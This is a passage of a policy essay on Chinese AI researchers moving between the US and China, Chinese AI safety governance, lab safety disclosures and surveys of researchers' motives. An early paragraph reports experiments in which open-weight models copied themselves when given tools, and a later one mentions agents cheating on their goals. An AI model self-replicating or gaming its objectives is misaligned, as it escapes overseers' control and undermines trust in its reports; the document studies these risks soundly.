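Labenz attended the launch of that hub in July 2026. The research presented there credited METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three American and British groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, and speakers said they hoped the hub would become like the shared safety offices in Berkeley and London. He also learned that a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American safety discussions every day and writes a report. Nobody can check that story because he promised his contacts anonymity, but the papers are public, and many closely match Western ones.

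Self-replication is a good example of a safety question that Fudan researchers could take up without hiring anyone from METR. In 2023 METR examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and proposed, among other limits, that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. That December Yang Min's group at Fudan gave two open-weight models the tools to copy themselves and told them to try. Meta's model made a working copy in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten.

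Researchers who work with similar models run into similar problems, so two teams can publish similar papers without having read each other's work. Labenz saw a Chinese team give a talk about confining hazardous knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch off. AE Studio and Anthropic had published nearly the same idea that month, and he thinks the Chinese team arrived at it independently.

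The Beijing meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helps to convene. The first, in Britain in October 2023, produced a letter warning that uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". Some of the same people have since worked on official reports. Zeng and Zhang advised on the first *International AI Safety Report*, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as a contributor.

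Like the Pugwash conferences, these dialogues have brought scientists together, but it is harder to show that they changed policy. The best evidence is that official language has moved in their direction. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policy body, warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Party's theory journal went further, warning that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown. China's travel approval requirements could keep staff at private labs out of these dialogues.

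Chinese regulators also had their own reasons to control AI. Between 2021 and 2023 they wrote rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, mostly to restrict politically sensitive content. Labenz recounts that for about six months in 2023 they did not let companies launch services like ChatGPT while they wrote the standards. So when safety experts began to gain influence in China, regulators already had the power to stop a release, which American safety teams often lack. The experts only had to persuade them to worry about more kinds of risk.

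AI safety work in China has had some success. Zhou Bowen, a returnee, chairs a new AI safety group at TC260, a national standards body. He has the authority to shape national standards, and he may do more for safety there than he could at any one lab. *AI Safety in China #26*, a Concordia AI newsletter, reports that CAICT, a state-backed tester, expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover frontier risks.

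Most officials still put everyday problems first. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a benchmark that responds to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

A serious accident in China might change those priorities faster than any visitor or returnee. So far the incidents have been minor. When the AI agent OpenClaw became a craze, officials issued a security warning within weeks. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues from the history of climate policy that Chinese leaders need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. If he is right, a returnee who presents testing as standard practice in San Francisco could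 even set AI safety work back.

### What returnees want to build

Researchers who return to China bring ambitions as well as caution. Yao Shunyu took his first degree at Tsinghua in the Yao Class, an elite programme that Andrew Yao founded. He then earned a doctorate at Princeton and worked on AI agents at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist. (A different Yao Shunyu, whose name differs by one character in Chinese, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind.) Tencent's Yao calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops better versions of itself, "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. Andrew Yao, by contrast, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.

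Yao Shunyu may have learned to aim for human-level AI at OpenAI and taken that goal to Tencent, but other Chinese labs did not need a returnee to adopt it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, studied only in China and has described human-level AI as the company's goal since 2023. Zhipu, which grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". OpenAI's goal was public, and ChatGPT's success showed that it was worth pursuing.

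Competition can also motivate researchers to race. Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match his skill within a year. He keeps building it because he thinks other companies would make him obsolete anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and wants the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. In the race model's terms, his enmity is high, and he would presumably feel much the same if nobody at DeepSeek had ever worked in America.

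Returnees might still have changed what their colleagues fear. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic take both seriously. A lab that adopts only the first belief has a reason to hurry but much less reason to worry about losing control of AI.

### Do returnee-led labs take more care?

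Directors with foreign experience improved the governance of listed Chinese companies, so one might expect labs led by returnees to test and publish more. The table compares five large developers and adds Zhipu so that DeepSeek is not the only one whose leader trained entirely in China.

| Lab | A leader of its AI work | Known safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Wu Yonghui: doctorate in California, then Google | Reported new department for AI data and safety |
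| Tencent | Yao Shunyu: Princeton, then OpenAI | Signed a domestic safety pledge |
| Alibaba | Zhou Jingren: Columbia, then Microsoft | Signed the pledge; CAICT has tested its models |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: Carnegie Mellon | Curbs on the use of its Kimi models for cyber attacks |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: Zhejiang University | Signed the pledge; reported internal tests; CAICT has tested its models |
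| Zhipu | Tang Jie: Tsinghua | Signed international commitments in 2024; staged release of GLM-5.3; CAICT has tested its models |

These entries are hard to compare, and some may be less significant than they seem. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit that ranks alongside the company's model developers, which could give it real authority. But most of the unit's listed work is finding, generating and cleaning training data. The unit's head previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, so the company appears to have drawn on its content moderation experience.

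DeepSeek, many of whose researchers trained in China, reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. It did publish a safety assessment of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after releasing the model. The journal's reviewers had asked for more detail, which suggests that a foreign institution can get a Chinese lab to disclose safety information without sending anyone to China.

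*AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) also notes DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from cheating on their goals, Moonshot's limits on cyber attacks and Zhipu's staged release. On this record, the two labs whose leaders trained in China have done at least as much public safety work as the four led by returnees. Six labs are too few to rule out a difference, and they vary in size, customers and exposure to regulators. Four of the six leaders studied abroad, as did at least six of the nine safety figures, so foreign study is evidently as common among the people racing to build powerful AI as among those who warn about it.

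### Thin commitments and what they leave out

One argument against taking Chinese safety promises seriously is that companies rarely publish safety results for their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had one by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

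Labenz reports that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. This sounds much better than the per-model count but is compatible with it, since a company that released 100 models and published results for one would be among his five. The per-model count makes companies that release each model in many sizes look worse, even though testing only the largest might give users most of the information they need. It also comes without an American figure for comparison.

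Written promises have not produced much either. Zhipu signed the frontier safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but Labenz found that the Chinese signatories never published the risk frameworks they had promised. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic version of the commitments. SCSP thinks a Chinese developer worries less about catastrophe than about breaking a rule on political content, which could threaten its business right away.

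China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to the goal itself, arguing that the Party's political aims limit what companies and scientists can do and that some of what the Chinese state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. *Anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security, so a government report on *anquan* might concern a rogue model, a data leak or a rumour about a senior leader. A returnee who joins a lab's *anquan* team could spend years filtering political speech and never test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

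Labenz replies that Chinese companies regard standard-setting as the government's job and might be overstepping if they published their own standards. Regulators there review services before launch and talk to companies weekly or even daily. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of America's lead in safeguards. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, but he also criticises it for weakening its scaling policy. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, also thinks it is becoming harder for Chinese companies to treat safety as a side issue.

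This is a good explanation of why Chinese labs publish so few policies, but a weaker defence of the models, because outsiders can't tell how much the official reviews check beyond forbidden content. CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT makes most of the results anonymous. Concordia AI is more open. Its public monitor scores 47 Chinese and foreign models by name, and in August 2026 it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. At least for now, a Beijing organisation can evidently publish unwelcome findings about Chinese products.

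The reply is weakest on open-weight models. Chinese rules apply mainly to the service a company runs, and many people in China trust the state to shut down a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts this attitude with fears in Silicon Valley. A shutdown might work inside China, where officials can order cloud companies to remove a model, but they cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded in Brazil. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. Even if a returnee builds an excellent monitor for a Chinese chatbot, it does not protect anyone from a person abroad who runs the same model without it.

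## Surveys and researchers' own reasons for moving

Apart from those who resign over safety, researchers who explain why they moved mostly cite work, family and visas, and rarely mention how carefully a lab tests its models. They may not consider testing when choosing a job, but the main survey on the subject did not include it as a possible answer.

### What AI researchers said in 2019

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in autumn 2019, 524 (17%) completed the survey. Respondents could choose as many reasons for moving abroad as they liked.

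| What matters when considering a move abroad | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Friends, family or other personal ties there | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives there | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

None of the six options mentions safety or ethics. The closest is the first, which the questionnaire illustrated with a job at "an attractive organization". Someone who would refuse to join a careless lab and someone who only wanted more computing power would both have ticked it.

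The 24% for current immigration difficulties includes citizens, who have no such difficulties. Among respondents in the United States with a foreign first degree, 40% cited them, compared with 14% in Switzerland. Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked respondents what held back AI research in the country where they worked. In the United States, 69% called visa problems a serious obstacle, compared with 44% in Britain and no more than 18% in each of China, Germany, France and Switzerland.

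People who have left the United States give visas less weight. In an earlier survey that Zwetsloot and colleagues cite, 58% of AI PhDs who left the country said job opportunities abroad were highly relevant to their decision, 57% said the same of family and friends, and only 33% said it of the immigration system. Easing visa rules can remove an obstacle for people who already want to come, but a country also needs employers they want to work for.

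The United States was by far the most popular destination in 2019. Of the respondents who lived elsewhere, 58% saw more than a 25% chance of moving there within three years. China appealed mainly to people who had studied there, 53% of whom saw the same chance of moving back. A strong scientific reputation may not be enough to attract anyone else. When *Nature* surveyed 2,314 readers in 2012, more than 60% expected China to lead in biology and physics by 2020, but only 8% said they would relocate there. The Straits Times similarly reported in October 2026 that China still had trouble recruiting foreigners.

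These answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the pandemic, ChatGPT and the $100,000 visa fee. Only 21 respondents lived in China, and the sample also underrepresents the researchers states most want. Compared with researchers who did not reply, respondents had weaker citation records and were more likely to work at universities than in industry.

### Fear among Chinese-origin scientists

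In 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen, often over undisclosed links with Chinese institutions. Agents arrested one of them, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

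*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; later published in *PNAS*) surveyed Chinese-origin scientists at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 and received 1,304 responses. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid of conducting research, 65% worried about working with partners in China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. But 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so most of those who had thought about leaving must have wanted this too.

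The most common reasons for feeling unsafe were government investigations (67%) and anti-Asian hatred and violence (65%). Ending the investigations would not necessarily reduce the hatred and violence. Junior faculty were more likely than senior faculty to consider leaving, and people who had held federal grants were more likely to do so than those who had not.

Of the surveyed researchers who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want this. Most feared being held liable for a mistake on a form. A computer scientist who gives up federal grants may seek funding from a company or join one. That would move some AI research away from public funders and the conditions they attach to their money, though the survey did not track where people went for support.

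Xie and colleagues warn that their figures probably exaggerate the harm. They had no national list to draw a random sample from, and scientists who felt threatened may have been more eager to reply. They conducted the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest. Two similar surveys had consistent results, but those surveys may share the same bias.

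There could also be a bias in the other direction. As a reason for feeling unsafe, 31% chose the fear that others might report what they said or did to the American or Chinese government. A respondent with that fear and a job offer from China would have good reason to skip the question about moving. In person, Chinese engineers and researchers described similar pressure to Sheehan and Zhuang, saying that American customs officers had confiscated and searched electronic devices belonging to them or to people they knew.

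*The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a study of the NIH investigations by Jia and colleagues, includes interviews with 12 scientists. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years as a direct result of the investigations. The interviews help explain why scientists publish less after an investigation, but they are weak evidence about young engineers at AI companies, because ten of the 12 scientists were senior and most worked in medicine or the life sciences.

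### Far more people think of leaving than leave

Respondents to the 2019 survey estimated their probability of moving, so their expectations can be compared with what happened. Of those in the United States, 63% named at least one country to which they thought they had more than a 25% chance of moving within three years. If they judged their chances correctly, at least about 16% of all U.S. respondents (0.63 × 0.25) should have left by late 2022.

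Chinese-origin researchers in the Carnegie follow-up left American institutions at about 2.3% a year, or 7% over three years. Even the top of the uncertainty range, 3.9% a year, gives only 11% over the same period. The survey covered a different group, researchers of every origin, including Europeans on short contracts. The pandemic also closed borders a few months after people answered, so some may have had to abandon real plans. Still, researchers probably overestimated how likely they were to move.

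The gap is wider for the 61% in the survey by Xie and colleagues, but that question counted anyone who had thought about leaving, however briefly. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that nearly 10,000 scientists in all fields returned to China between 2004 and 2022, more than half of them from the United States. American universities awarded about 5,500 science and engineering doctorates to Chinese students on temporary visas in 2020. Nineteen years of returns from the United States therefore equalled less than two years of new Chinese doctorates at that rate, though the count of returnees covers only scientists who published in both places.

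Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate when scientists returned to China. By 2018, the year the China Initiative began, annual returns among junior scholars were already four to five times their 2005–2010 level. By 2021 they were five to six times the 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences. Fear of investigation may have sped up the trend but cannot have started it, since investment in Chinese science, higher status and better pay were drawing people home before 2018.

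Survey and headcount results match more closely on where researchers go. Both show the United States keeping most of its researchers, and China attracting its own graduates much more than those of other countries. Both also show fewer students arriving in the United States. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 86% of scientists said recruiting top international students was harder than five years earlier, and the Tracker shows a growing share of Chinese-origin authors working in China. Asking published authors in America about their own plans could not have predicted this change, because it depended on students in Beijing and Shanghai who had not yet chosen a graduate school.

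The mix of scientists who return may also be changing. SCCEI reports that between 2003 and 2022, the best-performing Chinese scientists in America became about three percentage points more likely to return than weaker performers. This is consistent with the finding that junior faculty were more likely to consider leaving, since a scientist can be both junior and outstanding.

### Who can still move in 2026

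More recent accounts give similar reasons for returning to China. AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley*, a summary of a Financial Times report, lists infrastructure, schooling, uncertainty over American visas, and pay after tax and living costs. The point about pay came from recruiters, who make their living by persuading people to move. Some returnees also mentioned safety, apparently meaning their own and their family's.

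Some people who want to move no longer can. Li, the RSIS analyst, expected restrictions to hold back students and mid-career engineers more than elite researchers, and described the trend as "segmentation" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* in June 2026. Li added that established founders and executives may also still be able to move, while people starting new companies find it harder. Visa limits, export controls and security reviews have added uncertainty to what used to be mainly a career decision.

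This describes American rules better than Chinese ones. A famous researcher can get an O-1A visa, and a frontier lab can afford almost any fee. But China's travel approvals apply to leading staff because they are valuable. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes a further restriction in outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July 2026. Where an export is prohibited, the rules also limit companies' ability to send technical staff to work abroad, give technical guidance across borders or arrange training abroad.

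Seniority therefore makes it easier for a Chinese researcher to enter the United States and harder to leave China. A 24-year-old graduate in Hangzhou can probably still leave but may not get a US visa, while the chief scientist of a large Chinese lab would probably get the visa but may not be allowed to leave. If both sets of rules tighten, the people best able to move may be established Chinese researchers who already live in a third country such as Britain or Singapore.

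### Do movers think differently about risk?

The people who answered the migration questions in 2019 also answered questions about AI policy and safety. Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues reported separately that about two thirds of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. The same dataset could therefore show whether people who expected to move cared more about safety than those who expected to stay, but Zwetsloot and colleagues did not report that comparison.

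Comparing countries would be harder. With only 21 respondents in China, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, even if they were a random sample. Such a survey could detect only a very large difference between researchers in China and those in America.

A 2016 survey found a large difference by place of education, though on timing rather than danger. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 NeurIPS and ICML authors when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia thought there was an even chance of this within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. Expecting powerful AI sooner could make a researcher more careful, or more anxious to build it first.

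Grouping people by first degree also puts a Tsinghua graduate at Google in the same category as a Tsinghua graduate at Baidu. The 44-year gap therefore cannot show whether moving to America changed anyone's views. Comparing those two graduates would not settle the question either, because the one who went to Google may have held different views before leaving.

A better survey would question the same people before and after they move. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend repeated surveys of this kind to see how researchers' migration preferences change during a career. Adding a few questions, such as how long a lab should test a new model before releasing it, would show whether movers' views shifted towards those of their new colleagues. The cardiologists Molitor studied changed most of their practice within a year, so an annual survey might be frequent enough to catch a similar change in AI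 researchers.

### Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic

The physicist Yao Shunyu (not Tencent's chief AI scientist, whose name is spelled the same in English) resigned from Anthropic on 19 September 2025 and joined Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, he attributes about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with that description, but he did not see how he could stay.

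He says the other 60% was more complicated and mostly involved internal information that he could not disclose. The percentages are hard to interpret because few people can measure their own motives so exactly, and readers cannot weigh a public reason against undisclosed ones. His remark that he saw no way to stay suggests that the statements might have been enough by themselves.

Anthropic, a safety-minded lab, thus lost a researcher partly because of its language about a foreign country, but safety did not necessarily suffer. Yao had worked on the capabilities of Claude models, and his post does not mention safety testing at Anthropic or DeepMind. He also went to another company with a frontier safety policy. In the race model, his move slightly strengthened a competitor, as any capable engineer's move would.

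More than a third of AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, so hostile language about China could put off many potential recruits, but one resignation is too little evidence to estimate how many. Other Chinese researchers stayed at Anthropic, and some may have agreed with the statements, or disliked them but decided that the work mattered more.

Another reason Yao wanted a second employer was that Anthropic was his first job in AI, and he did not want one lab to bias his knowledge, especially now that companies no longer publish their core research. Researchers may have to work at another lab to learn how it trains its models, and probably also to learn how it tests them.
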